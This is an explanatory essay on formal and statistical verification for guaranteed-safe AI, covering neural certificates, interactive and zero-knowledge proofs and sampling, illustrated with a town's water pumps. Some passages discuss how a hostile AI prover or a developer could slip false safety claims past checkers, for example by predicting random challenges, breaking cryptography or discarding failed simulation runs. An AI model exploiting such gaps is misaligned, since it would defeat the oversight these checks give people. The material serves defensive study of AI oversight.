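In November 2025, ARIA's programme on guaranteed-safe AI cancelled the £18 million it had set aside for a team to train AI models to use the programme's mathematical tools. In an interview published by ARIA, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that each leading model of the previous year had been more capable than expected, and that general AI would probably soon acquire many of the necessary skills by default. Dalrymple had already thought it more likely than not that no team would win the money, and quickly agreed when ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping immediately.

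So ARIA decided it no longer needed to pay for better provers. It moved the money to tools for writing, storing and checking models and proofs, and broadened their intended use from controlling physical systems to software and hardware in general. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. AI companies could also use the tools in training, because a model can't satisfy a proof checker with code that only passes a few tests.

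Ammann's thesis of May 2026 made cybersecurity the first area of application. It cites an American defence programme in which verified software, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks by professional testers, even on a manned helicopter. Ammann concedes that proof effort has "historically scaled poorly with system size" but expects AI to change this. On its programme page, ARIA now invites teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week cycles, while a separate team tries to break it.

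Ammann expects proofs several orders of magnitude larger than today's and asks for checking that is fast, parallel and "not gated on a serial kernel bottleneck", so that no single small program has to go through all the steps one after another. The large proofs suggest that this is feasible when a problem splits into independent cases. Heule divided the Schur number five problem into more than ten million cases, and Fichte and Szeider checked the Latin squares proof in 737 separate pieces, which took about seven minutes each on average.

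With enough machines, the wait for such a check depends mainly on the largest piece, although the total computation stays the same.

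## Neural-network certificates for continuous systems

A modeller can list the conditions of a pump as working, degraded or failed, but pressures, voltages and speeds vary continuously, so a certificate about them has to be a function that covers infinitely many states. Ammann recommends training a neural network to be that function when writing one by hand is "hopeless". ARIA's software would store each certificate with its model and keep the counterexamples from failed attempts for the AI's next search. These networks are usually small and easy to send, but checking that one is a valid certificate can take a great deal of computation.

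### Functions that prove stability and safety

Suppose the town also lets an AI set the speeds of its pumps. The state now consists of two continuous quantities, the pressure in the mains and the level of the reservoir. After a pipe bursts, the AI should bring both back to normal without letting the pressure fall so low that dirty water seeps in.

A Lyapunov function, named after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, works like height in a bowl. It is zero at the normal state, positive everywhere else, and lower after every step, so the system keeps moving towards normal. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, state the conditions for a system that moves from state x to state g(x), with its normal state at x*:

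V(x*) = 0, and for every other x, V(x) > 0 and V(g(x)) < V(x)

A barrier function proves that a system never enters an unsafe state, whether or not the system ever settles down. The function's value is low wherever the system may start and high in every unsafe state, and it can never rise from the low level to the high one as the system runs. Random disturbances usually make such a rise possible, so a stochastic barrier function gives an upper bound on its probability instead. The V that bounded the risk of pump failure was a stochastic barrier function.

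Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, introduced a function that does both jobs, the reach-avoid supermartingale. It proves that with probability at least p, the system reaches a target region without first entering an unsafe one. The conditions are:

- V is at least 0 everywhere.
- V is at most 1 in every starting state.
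- V is at least 1/(1 − p) in every unsafe state.
- Outside the target, wherever V is at most 1/(1 − p), its expected value one step later is lower by at least some fixed amount ε.

For the town's limit of one in 10,000, p is 0.9999, so V would have to climb from 1 to 10,000 before the pressure became unsafe. A non-negative quantity that falls on average has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of ever climbing that far, by an argument close to the one for the pumps. V also can't keep falling by ε forever without going below zero, so the system must eventually reach the target or one of the rare high values.

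This guarantee has no time limit, and the work of checking it doesn't depend on the time horizon. Žikelić and colleagues contrast it with methods that replace the continuous system with a finite Markov decision process. Those methods add a small error at every step, so they need more states for a longer horizon.

### The learner and the verifier

Žikelić and colleagues start with a controller trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, which uses trial and reward. A learner then trains V on a sample of states, with a penalty wherever one of the conditions fails, and can adjust the controller at the same time. Because the conditions could still fail between the sampled states, a verifier searches the whole space for violations, and any violating state it finds is added to the training sample. Training and verification repeat until the verifier has confirmed every condition or time runs out.

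The learner acts as the untrusted prover, so only the verifier has to be correct. The certificate is also small. Žikelić and colleagues used networks with two hidden layers of 128 units. For a system with two variables, such a network has about 17,000 parameters, which take up roughly 70 kilobytes.

### Checking every point of a continuous space

The verifier can't test infinitely many states one by one, so it has to draw conclusions about whole neighbourhoods. Žikelić and colleagues lay a grid over the space and test a stricter inequality at the grid points:

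E[V(next state)] < V(grid point) − τK

Here τ is the greatest distance from any state to the nearest grid point, and K is an upper limit on how much the difference between the inequality's two sides can change per unit of distance. K is calculated from Lipschitz constants, which are upper limits on how steep a function can be. A small shift in the state changes the value of V there. It also changes the next state, both through the physics and through the controller's response. K adds up these effects.

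Suppose V is 0.80 at some grid point, its expected next value is 0.74, and K is 20. The margin of 0.06 then covers every state within 0.06/20 = 0.003 of that point. If the other points have similar margins, about 170 of them cover a single variable that runs from 0 to 1.

The verifier also has to bound the expected next value of V, because nobody can calculate it exactly for a neural network. It splits the random disturbance into intervals, finds an upper bound on V for each, and averages these bounds, weighted by the intervals' probabilities. Two random variables with ten intervals each require 100 bounds for every grid point. A quantity without probabilities, such as the residents' demand, adds another axis to the grid, because the inequality has to hold for each of its values.

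The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 cells per axis, a system with two variables has 10,000 cells and one with four has 100 million. Ten variables give 10^20 cells, which would take more than 3,000 years to check at a billion cells per second. This is state explosion again, even though the network that represents V may be hardly any larger.

A stricter safety limit makes the grid finer as well. Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, point out that V has to climb from at most 1 in the starting states to at least 1/(1 − p) in the unsafe ones, so its steepness must be at least

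(1/(1 − p) − 1) / (distance between the starting and the unsafe states)

If that distance is 1, the steepness is at least 99 for a limit of one in 100 and at least 9,999 for the town's limit. In a starting state V is at most 1 and can't drop below 0, so τK has to be less than 1. For the town's limit, the spacing between grid points must therefore be less than about a ten-thousandth of the distance. Even with only two variables, a uniform grid that fine has about 100 million cells on a square whose sides equal the distance. Each tighter limit requires more computation here, whereas the table for the pumps had the same number of rows whatever limit the town chose.

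Slack in the system reduces the number of cells needed. If V falls twice as fast with the same steepness, the cells can be twice as wide, so a system with five variables needs only 1/32 as many.

### When the check takes longer than the search

The condition to be checked combines V, the controller, the model of the physics and V again into one larger network. The verifier has to show that no input pushes this network's output past a limit. This is the general problem of neural-network verification, which is NP-hard because a network can compute any Boolean formula, and proving that there is no violation is then like proving the formula unsatisfiable. Unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, some valid neural certificates have no short proof of validity.

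Ammann's statement that checking a neural certificate takes far less work than finding one therefore can't be true of all neural certificates. It might still be true of the ones people train in practice. *Neural Model Checking* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, 2024) reports how long both finding and checking took. ARIA helped to fund the paper, and Ammann's thesis lists it as further reading.

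The systems were digital circuits, which have finitely many states and no probabilities. To prove that a buffer fills up again and again, for example, the team trained a network to output a value that falls at every step until the buffer is full. Such a value can't fall forever, so the buffer must fill. A solver then searched for any single step of the circuit where the buffer isn't full and the value doesn't fall.

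The networks were tiny, with hidden layers of 8 and 5 units. Even so, the method solved 180 of 194 tasks within five hours each, while the better of two commercial tools solved 156 and the better of two academic tools solved 117. It failed on all ten tasks from the VGA design because training got stuck.

The paper's abstract gives as one reason for this success that "checking a certificate is much simpler than finding one", but training was faster than checking on 97 per cent of the tasks and at least ten times faster on 46 per cent. Training usually took less than five minutes. Using a certificate saved work compared with analysing the circuit directly, because the solver had to consider only one step at a time instead of endless runs. But most of the computation went into the check, which anyone who distrusts the prover would have to repeat.

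### Making the check easier

An even grid wastes most of its cells on regions where V decreases by much more than required. Badings and colleagues split only the cells that fail the test. If the original condition fails at the grid point itself, no finer grid can help, so the verifier returns the point to the learner as a counterexample. Otherwise, the verifier splits the cell, using smaller pieces if the cell failed by a wide margin.

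Graphics processors help too, because each cell can be checked separately. Li and colleagues describe a widely used verifier, α,β-CROWN, which first searches for a counterexample and then tries to prove the inequality for the whole region at once. If both attempts fail, it splits the region and bounds each part, tens of thousands at a time. If it reaches the time limit before finishing, it returns "inconclusive", and a cautious gatekeeper would have to reject the certificate.

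For each cell, α,β-CROWN encloses every curved operation between straight lines and combines the lines into one straight-line bound on the final result. This bound is lowest at a corner of the cell, so its minimum is easy to calculate. The procedure takes about as long as computing a gradient, the basic step in training a network.

The straight-line method usually gives much tighter bounds than interval arithmetic, which handles each quantity's range separately. If x lies between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic puts x − x between −1 and 1, although the answer is always 0. The straight-line method uses the fact that both terms are the same x.

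A newer technique discards parts of the space that the verifier has already dealt with. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), it more than halved both the problem size and the running time for neural Lyapunov functions.

People can also choose a form of certificate that is easy to check. Žikelić and colleagues give V a final layer that never outputs a negative number, so the first condition holds automatically, and they penalise steep networks during training. Badings and colleagues go further and train the logarithm of V. For the town's limit, V would have to reach 10,000, but its logarithm has to reach only 9.2. In one of their examples with the same limit, this makes the cells more than 60 times as wide, which reduces the number of cells by a factor of about 3,600 when there are two variables.

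Their other improvement is a tighter limit on the network's steepness. Calculating a network's exact Lipschitz constant, or maximum steepness, is intractable, so verifiers use an upper limit, and a loose limit makes the grid finer than it needs to be. For a toy network, Badings and colleagues lowered the limit from 10 to 4. With both improvements, they could verify success probabilities of up to 99.9999 per cent, well above what the town asks for.

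These methods make the verifier faster but also larger. A grid check with interval arithmetic can be a short program, whereas α,β-CROWN is a large, highly optimised one that few people could audit. The large verifier could instead act as part of the prover and output its final list of cells, much as other verifiers write proof logs. A small checker would then confirm the bound on each cell and that the cells leave no gaps. It wouldn't have to work out where to split, but it would still have to visit every cell.

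### How far the experiments have got

Žikelić and colleagues tested their method on three systems with two variables each, with a time limit of three hours. They certified a success probability of 93.3 per cent for a simple linear system, 92.1 per cent for keeping a pendulum upright and 90.4 per cent for steering round obstacles. These certificates allow a risk of failure 670 to 960 times the town's limit.

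The method did worse with controllers that had received only a fifth of the usual initial training. All three attempts to find a certificate for such a controller ran out of time when the team kept the controller fixed, but two of the three succeeded when the learner could also change the controller. So it may be easier to train a controller and its certificate together than to certify a controller that somebody else has trained.

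*Training with Hard Constraints* (Kong, Escobar and colleagues, 2026) gives the most informative figures on scaling. Its method builds the bounds into the training. In each round, the program calculates the worst possible violation in every cell and changes the network to reduce the total. When the total reaches zero, the certificate is valid. The program regularly splits the worst cells and merges neighbours that pass easily.

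All the systems in the table move continuously in time under random disturbances, and the certified success probability is 95 per cent for each. The growth process is a standard random process, and the team could add variables to it without changing its structure. For the last two systems, the program trained a controller along with the certificate.

| System (Kong and colleagues) | Variables | Cells | Time |
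|---|---|---|---|
| Random growth process | 2 | 607 | 14 seconds |
| Random growth process | 3 | 7,319 | 11 minutes |
| Random growth process | 4 | 61,228 | 71 minutes |
| Random growth process | 5 | 342,208 | 32 hours |
| Lorenz system, a chaotic model | 3 | 68,502 | 4 hours |
| XV-15 tilt-rotor aircraft | 3 | 167,411 | 23 hours |

An earlier method by Neustroev and colleagues ran out of memory on the three-variable growth process after creating 434,186 cells. Adaptive splitting reduces the number of cells needed. An even grid with 100 cells per axis would have 10 billion cells for five variables, about 29,000 times as many as Kong and colleagues used.

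The time still grows exponentially, though. Each added variable multiplied it by about 20 on average. If that continued, ten variables would take around 12,000 years on the same desktop computer, and a machine a thousand times faster could handle only about two more variables in the same time. Other factors also affect the time. The aircraft took 128 times as long as the growth process with three variables, partly because its aerodynamics are complicated and partly because the program also had to find a controller.

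These times are for the search. A checker given the finished network and its list of cells would only have to compute the final round of bounds, a small part of the work because training computes such bounds many times. Here, unlike in the circuit experiments, checking takes much less computation than finding. The number of cells also grew more slowly than the time, increasing about eightfold with each added variable. At that rate, ten variables would need about 13 billion cells, which a bank of graphics processors could probably check in a reasonable time. This is a rough extrapolation from one easy system, but it suggests that a better prover could handle somewhat larger systems before checking became the obstacle.

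A stricter limit would add to both. In simulations, every controller that Kong and colleagues trained succeeded every time, so the true risk may be far below the certified 5 per cent, but the town would still need a certificate for a risk of one in 10,000. It would also have to repeat most of the check after any change to the controller, because the controller affects V's expected next value in every cell outside the target.

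Kong and colleagues did reach ten variables in about ten seconds with a different method that tests 100,000 randomly chosen states. The conditions could still fail in some small region, and the bound on the risk doesn't hold if they do. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025), an overview of the field, describes a similar shift from using solvers to testing samples and refers to "an acute need for scalable solutions".

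### The distance to a power grid

Ammann's example is a neural network that keeps a power grid stable. In the simplest standard model of a grid's motion, each generator has two variables, the angle and speed of its rotor. Kong and colleagues managed five variables, which is enough for two generators. A grid with 100 generators has about 200, not counting voltages, the generators' control systems or the weather that drives wind farms. Even splitting each variable's range into just two halves gives about 10^60 cells.

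Proving stability without random disturbances is easier because the verifier has no expected values to bound, but the number of cells grows in the same way. Faster processors and better splitting can't make up a difference of this size. A certificate for a whole grid would need a structure that the checker can exploit, such as a V that is a sum of terms, each involving only a few neighbouring generators. The checker could then test inequalities in a few variables at a time, provided the generators influence one another weakly enough for such a V to exist.

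## Interactive proofs, in which the prover bears the cost

All these certificates list states, cells or steps of a proof, and the checker has to go through the whole list. A checker that can ask the prover randomly chosen questions doesn't have to go through it all, but it has a small chance of error.

Czerner, Esparza and Winslow (2026), in *iSMC*, give an example with two graphs. The prover claims that no renaming of the points turns one graph into the other. With 20 points, a written proof that went through every renaming would cover 2.4 billion billion of them. Instead, the checker secretly picks one of the graphs, shuffles the names of its points and asks the prover which graph it started from. If the claim is true, a capable prover can always tell. If it is false, the shuffled graph could have come from either, so the prover can only guess, and the chance of guessing right 20 times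 in a row is below one in a million.

### What an interactive proof can establish

In an interactive proof, an honest prover can always convince the checker of a true claim, and no prover, however powerful, can convince it of a false one except with a tiny probability. The checker must run in time polynomial in the length of the claim. IP is the class of questions whose yes answers have such proofs.

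In December 1989, Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan showed that IP contains the counting problems, and 13 days later Shamir showed that IP = PSPACE, according to the dates in *Lecture Notes 22*.

PSPACE, the class of questions that can be answered with a moderate amount of memory, includes the main finite-horizon questions about succinct models. One is whether a fixed policy keeps the risk to at most 1 in 10,000 over a moderate number of steps. This question remains in PSPACE even if the guarantee must hold for the worst pattern of demand. Another is whether a good enough policy exists. All of these questions therefore have interactive proofs, although some true answers almost certainly have no short written certificate.

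Interactive proofs with a single prover can't settle problems outside PSPACE, because a program with moderate memory can go through all possible conversations one at a time and work out the best prover's chance of success. That answers the original question. If the horizon is unlimited, deciding whether a good enough policy exists is EXPTIME-complete, so it probably has no interactive proof of this kind.

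### The sum-check protocol

The main tool behind Shamir's theorem is the sum-check protocol, which proves what a polynomial adds up to over all combinations of 0 and 1. Take three pumps, and suppose again that the network fails if pump 1 is out of order together with at least one of the other two. If 1 stands for "out" and 0 for "working", the polynomial

f(x, y, z) = x(y + z − yz)

equals 1 for every combination in which the network fails and 0 for every other. The prover claims that f adds up to 3 over the eight combinations.

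Both sides calculate modulo a prime number, here 101, which means that they add or subtract multiples of 101 until each result lies between 0 and 100. Every round eliminates one variable:

- In round 1, the prover adds up f over all values of y and z, leaves x open and sends the result, 3x. The checker tries x = 0 and x = 1 and gets 0 + 3 = 3, as claimed. It then picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 7, and substitutes it for x. The prover must now show that f(7, y, z) adds up to 21.
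- In round 2, the prover leaves y open and sends 7y + 7. The checker confirms that 7 + 14 = 21 and picks another random number, say 5, which makes the next claim 42.
- In round 3, the prover sends 35 − 28z. The checker confirms that 35 + 7 = 42 and picks 3. The claim is now that f(7, 5, 3) = 35 − 84 = −49, or 52 modulo 101.
- Finally, the checker calculates f(7, 5, 3) itself. It gets 7 × (5 + 3 − 15) = −49, which matches, and accepts.

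No pump can be in condition 7, but the formula still has a value there, and the checker can use such values to catch false claims. Suppose the prover claims a total of 2. To pass the first test, it has to send a line other than the correct one, such as 2x. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, in this case x = 0. Unless the checker happens to pick 0, the prover then has to defend another false claim. If the checker picks 7, for example, the prover has to claim that the remaining total is 14 when it is really 21. The same happens in each later round, until the checker finds the error through its own calculation.

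The prover has at most a 1 in 101 chance of escaping in each round, so at most 3 in 101 overall. For n variables, none raised to a power higher than d, and a prime p, the bound is

Pr(a false claim passes) ≤ nd/p

This is because two different polynomials of degree d in one variable agree at no more than d points. Katz's *ZK Proofs* gives the general version, the Schwartz–Zippel lemma. With 1,000 variables, d = 2 and the prime 2⁶¹ − 1, the chance of error is below 1 in 10¹⁵.

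a16z crypto's *The Sum-check Protocol* explains that the checker evaluates the polynomial at a single point instead of at every combination. The prover must send its line before it learns the 7, because otherwise it could choose a false line that gives the right value at 7.

### Turning failing histories into a sum

Probabilities enter as whole-number weights. If each of the three pumps is out with probability 0.1, "out" gets the weight 1 and "working" the weight 9:

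x(y + z − yz)(9 − 8x)(9 − 8y)(9 − 8z)

This polynomial adds up to 19, and the weights of all eight combinations add up to 1,000. The failure probability is therefore 19/1,000, or 0.019, the same as from the certified counter's circuit.

For a 24-hour guarantee, engineers can describe each pump's condition in each hour with a few 0-or-1 variables. The polynomial is then a product of factors that represent the model's rules. Each factor but the last is the weight of a change in conditions from one hour to the next, or zero if that change is impossible. The last factor is 1 if the network has failed and 0 otherwise. Summing the polynomial over all histories therefore gives the total weight of those in which the network fails.

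Complicated rules produce high powers, which weaken the error bound and lengthen the messages. Since 0 and 1 don't change when squared, the protocol can add steps that replace x² and higher powers with x, and test each replacement with a random question. The totals also become huge. Twenty pumps over 24 hours make 480 updates, so if every probability is a whole number of hundredths, the weights add up to 100⁴⁸⁰, a number with 961 digits. The prime can still be much smaller if the checker picks it at random after the prover has stated the total.

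Everything in the model must be expressed as arithmetic of this kind. Water pressure, for example, must be represented with a finite number of levels. If the policy is a neural network, its multiplications and rounding become operations on bits, and the checker has to evaluate all of them at the random point.

### What the prover has to compute

The checker's work grows moderately with the length of the model's description, but the honest prover has to add up exponentially many values. With 60 variables and no shortcuts, the prover must add up more than a billion billion values for the first message alone.

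A better prover goes through the joint states hour by hour, which takes roughly as much work as filling in the pump table. That is feasible for the 3.5 billion joint states of twenty pumps, and the town's checker would not have to read a 28-gigabyte list. It is not feasible for the 12 billion billion joint states of forty pumps, because an interactive proof makes the result of a calculation easy to check but the prover still has to do the calculation.

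A very capable AI changes this less than one might expect. It may find regularities that shorten the sums, for example by reducing the states of twenty identical pumps to 231 sets of counts. But the prover must supply exact values at points it can't predict, and it can't get these from an insight or a simulation that only shows that the risk is far below the limit. For the hardest succinct models, answering the checker requires solving a PP-complete counting problem, which even a very capable AI can't do quickly if no fast algorithm exists.

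The AI could help more by finding a compact formula for V, the function that bounds the risk. The checker can test V's inequality in any one state but not in all of them. The number of violations is a sum over joint states and levels of demand, so sum-check can prove that it is zero. The prover then goes through the joint states only once, instead of once per hour, and needs no probabilities for the demand. Its work still grows exponentially with the number of pumps.

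For calculations that the prover can feasibly do, "doubly efficient" proofs keep the prover's work moderate too. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum built such proofs in 2008 for calculations that divide well into parallel steps, as Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues recount in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024). In these proofs, the checker's running time is nearly proportional to the length of the input.

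These protocols need the calculation to be written out in full, and they don't work in general if it consults a black box, such as a person's judgement or the web. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) reports that the alignment team at Britain's AI Security Institute considers the black-box case essential for AI safety. One response is debate, in which two AI models defend opposing answers before a weaker judge, but it assumes that the models are equally able and that one of them is truthful.

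Chen and colleagues use a single prover instead. An earlier result shows that this can't work for every calculation that uses a black box, so they add conditions, for example that the answer must stay the same if a small fraction of the black box's replies are wrong. The checker can then test a random sample of the replies. If more than 1 per cent are wrong, 500 random tests have a less than 1 per cent chance of missing them all. Guaranteed-safe AI mostly avoids the black-box problem because its world model is written out, but the problem would arise if the specification relied on people to judge what counts as harm.

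### Interactive proofs in working software

For three decades, people hardly used these protocols to check automated reasoning, because the textbook prover tries every combination. In *Making IP = PSPACE Practical*, Couillard, Czerner and colleagues (2023) built a prover on binary decision diagrams, which many solvers already use. Such a diagram represents a yes-or-no function as a flow chart that tests one variable at a time and shares repeated parts. Its size can be tiny compared with the number of combinations. Couillard and colleagues found that the diagrams a solver builds as it works already encode the polynomials the prover needs.

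Certification therefore made the calculation take only about 2.8 times as long. The team tested their tool, blic, on 172 formulas with alternating "for every" and "there is", a standard form of PSPACE problem. It solved 96 within ten minutes each, while three established solvers solved between 87 and 98. The protocol's code is about 400 lines long.

On the largest version of a domino game, blic took 25 seconds to solve the problem and answer the checker's questions. Blic and the checker exchanged about 139 megabytes, and the checker needed one second. A rival solver that writes conventional proofs took 81 minutes and produced a 7.8-gigabyte proof, which took another 86 minutes to check. The rival and its checker are written in Python, a slow language, which explains part of the time difference.

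In May 2026, Czerner and colleagues extended the method to model checking. Their tool, iSMC, sends the checker a log of the solver's operations on diagrams, and the checker tests the log's conclusions without repeating the operations. On 53 competition problems that iSMC finished within 15 minutes, checking took at most 3.6 seconds and was on average 33 times faster than the prover. Solving and certifying together took about twice as long as solving alone. But the solver was on average 5.8 times slower than NuSMV, an established model checker that doesn't produce certificates. The log can also be very long, and on some problems the checker took almost as long as the prover.

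This is the division of labour that the proposals call for, but neither team tested the method on failure probabilities. A failure probability requires counts, which blic can certify, but at present only when they are below about 2.3 billion billion. The diagrams can also grow exponentially, in which case the prover fails before checking begins.

iSMC has a further weakness that matters if the prover is hostile. The original protocol starts from the final result and works back towards the inputs. To save memory, the tested version instead follows the solver's own order, from the inputs to the result, which reveals the random numbers too early. This is safe only if the prover forgets each question before the next one. Czerner and colleagues find that reasonable for a solver that may be faulty but isn't malicious. A guaranteed-safe system can't assume it about a powerful AI, so it would need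 the original order and more memory.

In iSMC's experiments, each check had at most about a one in four million chance of error. A hostile prover that submitted a false certificate every hour for a year would therefore have up to a 0.2 per cent chance of getting at least one accepted. Running every check twice with new random numbers reduces the chance of error to below one in ten trillion per attempt.

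### Models trained to prove their answers

Amit and colleagues train the AI model itself to act as the prover. A "self-proving" model gives an answer and then responds to queries from a checker that people wrote for that task. Ammann's thesis for ARIA lists the paper as further reading.

For every input, the checker rejects a wrong answer with high probability, no matter which model gave it. But the model is guaranteed to answer correctly and prove it only on average, over inputs like those in training. A maintenance AI could therefore prove its decisions safe on 99 mornings out of 100 and fail on the morning after an unusual storm. The checker would almost certainly still reject a false claim that morning, but the town would have to use its fallback.

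One training method has the model imitate conversations that the checker accepted. The other rewards the model whenever the checker accepts, which works only if the model already succeeds some of the time. Amit and colleagues trained a small model to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers and prove its answer. Such answers have very short proofs. To prove that 3 is the greatest common divisor of 21 and 15, it is enough to show that 3 divides both and that 3 = 3 × 15 − 2 × 21, since any common divisor must then divide 3 as well. The experiment shows that a model can learn to produce proofs, but it gives little evidence about hard claims. The method also requires an interactive proof for the task, and Amit and colleagues leave open which tasks have one.

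### Succinct proofs and secret certificates

An interactive proof convinces only the party that chose the questions, because anyone else would have to trust that the questions were random. This is awkward if several companies or states want to check the same AI. Succinct proofs solve this by using a cryptographic function to derive the questions from the prover's messages, so that everyone can check one short message.

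Such a message can show that the prover has a long certificate that an ordinary checker would accept. In principle, even the two-petabyte proof for Schur number five could shrink to a message that takes moments to check. But the prover would have to account for every step of the ordinary check, which took 137,000 hours. If proving a step took even 100 times as long as running it, producing the message would take almost 14 million hours.

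Succinct proofs also give a weaker guarantee than sum-check, which works even against provers with unlimited computing power. A succinct proof can be trusted only if the prover can't break the cryptography, which is a risky assumption if the prover is an AI that may be better at cryptography than any person.

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests using such proofs between parties that distrust each other, for instance to show that a computing cluster has stayed below an agreed limit on training computation. A company could also prove its AI's policy safe while keeping the policy secret. Ammann's later thesis acknowledges that these methods need further work to suit the scale of the programme.

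In *Towards Practical Zero-Knowledge Proof for PSPACE*, Karthikeyan, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured how long this takes on formulas of the same type that blic solves. They judged that using sum-check directly would take too much computation, so their prover starts with a conventional proof, or a winning strategy that settles the formula, and shows that it is valid without revealing it. Within 100 seconds, the protocols verified 72 per cent of the formulas for which the team could obtain a proof, and 82 per cent of those for which it could obtain a strategy.

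In one application, an AI company proves to a client that it has a plan that reaches a goal from any starting state, however the surroundings behave. The proof doesn't reveal the plan. Verifying such plans took up to 1,200 seconds. This guarantee is close to what the town needs against unpredictable demand, but it involves no probabilities, and the prover must first find a proof or strategy of manageable size.

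## Sampling and estimation in place of proof

Written certificates and interactive proofs both need a prover that can work out the answer, and there may be no such prover for a network of forty pumps. Where nobody can find a proof, the definition given by Dalrymple and colleagues also allows an estimated upper bound on the probability of harm, as long as the estimate converges when the verifier gets more computation. Using a coarser model also gives up accuracy to save work, but it still yields a proof about that model. An estimate might be wrong even about the model, and how much the town can rely on it depends on the estimation method.

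### The scale of verifiers

The paper ranks verifiers from 0 to 10. The lower levels start with no quantitative guarantee and move up through ad hoc and standardised tests to fuzzing, in which a program keeps generating new inputs to try to trigger a failure. None of these methods quantifies the faults that remain.

To see what the higher levels add, suppose a town's demand is either normal or heavy each hour and nothing else is uncertain. A day then has nearly 17 million possible demand patterns, and the verifier tries them one by one.

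- At level 6, the verifier would eventually cover every pattern if it ran for ever. If it finds no failure in a week, the town knows only that the patterns tried so far are safe.
- At level 7, it also uses the AI's internal workings to look first where trouble seems likeliest. Failures should turn up sooner, but a clean result still sets no limit on the risk.
- At level 8, a formula gives the share of possibilities covered so far. After 16 million patterns, the town knows that less than 5 per cent remain. If all patterns are equally likely, the risk is below 5 per cent. If they have no probabilities, one of the remaining patterns could still bring down the network.
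- At level 9, the verifier gives a sound bound, which the true probability of failure in the world model never exceeds. The pump table and the function V provide bounds of this kind.
- At level 10, the proof is also short enough for people to read, understand and check.

Dalrymple and colleagues write that strong guarantees need level 8, 9 or 10. A verifier that would take longer than the age of the universe to converge still qualifies for level 6, so the town cannot base a decision on convergence alone. Level 10 would exclude nearly all the large machine-made proofs that people have measured, but level 9 is sufficient for formal proofs, according to the paper.

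### Counting failures in simulations

Statistical model checking estimates a failure probability by running the world model many times with random numbers. For the pumps, each run starts with every pump working, draws the pumps' conditions hour by hour under the chosen policy, and records whether the network failed within the 24 hours.

Suppose the town wants the measured share of failures to be within ε of the true probability, and accepts a chance of at most δ that it isn't. An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 gives a sufficient number of runs:

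N = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this is about 18,400 runs. Reducing ε to 0.0001 raises the number to about 184 million, because dividing ε by 100 multiplies the runs by 10,000.

The town needs far fewer runs if none of them fails. When the true failure probability is p, the chance of N clean runs is (1 − p)ᴺ, which drops below 5 per cent once N reaches about 3/p. N clean runs therefore support an upper bound of 3/N on the failure probability with 95 per cent confidence, which statisticians call the rule of three. The town's limit of one in 10,000 requires about 30,000 clean runs, and a limit of one in a billion requires about 3 billion.

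Neither formula contains the number of states, so sampling avoids state explosion. For twenty pumps, 30,000 runs take about 14 million single-pump updates, and for forty pumps about 29 million. An ordinary computer can do either in about a second, although the table for forty pumps would have 12 billion billion rows for every hour. The policy can be a large neural network, because the simulator only has to run it, not analyse it.

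Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver intervening, and conclude that its failure rate is "probably" below one in a million miles. The same calculation gives only about 63 per cent confidence in that figure. At 95 per cent confidence, the upper bound is three failures in a million miles. They also warn that the inference fails if other drivers start behaving differently around such cars. In a simulation, the world model determines how everybody behaves, so the inference depends on whether the model gets that behaviour right.

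A bound from simulation comes closest to level 8. It quantifies the risk after a finite time, but bad luck can make it false. At 95 per cent confidence, a policy slightly over the limit passes about one test in twenty, so a developer who can keep submitting bad policies will soon get one through. To cut the chance of passing such a policy to one in a billion, the town needs about 207,000 clean runs, only seven times as many as before.

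### Who has to run them

A developer's record of 30,000 clean runs is not a certificate, because the developer could have thrown away the failures or searched for random numbers that avoid them, and an outsider who repeated the recorded runs would not detect either. The checker has to draw its own random numbers after the developer has fixed the policy, for the same reason that the prover in the sum-check protocol has to send its line before it learns the checker's random number. Several companies or states could share one test if they generated the random numbers together in public.

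The tester also has to fix the number of runs in advance, or they could stop when the results happen to look good. Confidence sequences remove this restriction because their bound holds at every point in the test simultaneously. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) applies them to models like the town's.

With these precautions, the checker does all the computation and needs no prover, and for the pumps that computation is trivial. So where every uncertainty has a probability and the tolerable risk isn't tiny, anyone who can run the model can check a safety claim with little computation. This is easier than checking most certificates, provided the town is content with statistical confidence.

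### Where simulation fails

Sampling is harder for small risks because it requires many more runs. Three billion runs of the twenty pumps would take about 24 minutes at a billion updates per second. But if each run of a more detailed model takes one second, 30,000 runs take a little over eight hours on one machine, and 3 billion take 95 years.

The true risk also has to be well below the limit. If it is half the limit, there is only a 22 per cent chance that all 30,000 runs finish without a failure. If it is a tenth of the limit, the chance is 74 per cent. If the risk is not well below the limit, the town has to plan for some failures and do more runs.

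Nondeterminism is a worse problem. A simulator can't leave the demand open, so someone has to give it a rule, called a scheduler, for choosing between normal and heavy demand. *Model Checking Probabilistic Multiparty Session Types* (2026) explains that a model that mixes chance with nondeterminism has well-defined probabilities only once a scheduler is fixed. The safety question is whether any scheduler pushes the probability of an error above a threshold. *Efficient Probabilistic Model Checking for Relational Reachability* (Gerlach, Winkler and colleagues, 2025) uses this question as its standard example.

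Simulation runs without a failure bound the risk only for the scheduler used in those runs. A scheduler that reacts to the condition of twenty pumps makes a choice for each joint state in each hour, so there are 2 to the power of about 84 billion possible schedulers. *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling* (2025) belongs to a line of research that draws schedulers at random and simulates each one. The worst scheduler found gives a lower bound on the worst-case risk, but a scheduler that was not drawn may be much worse.

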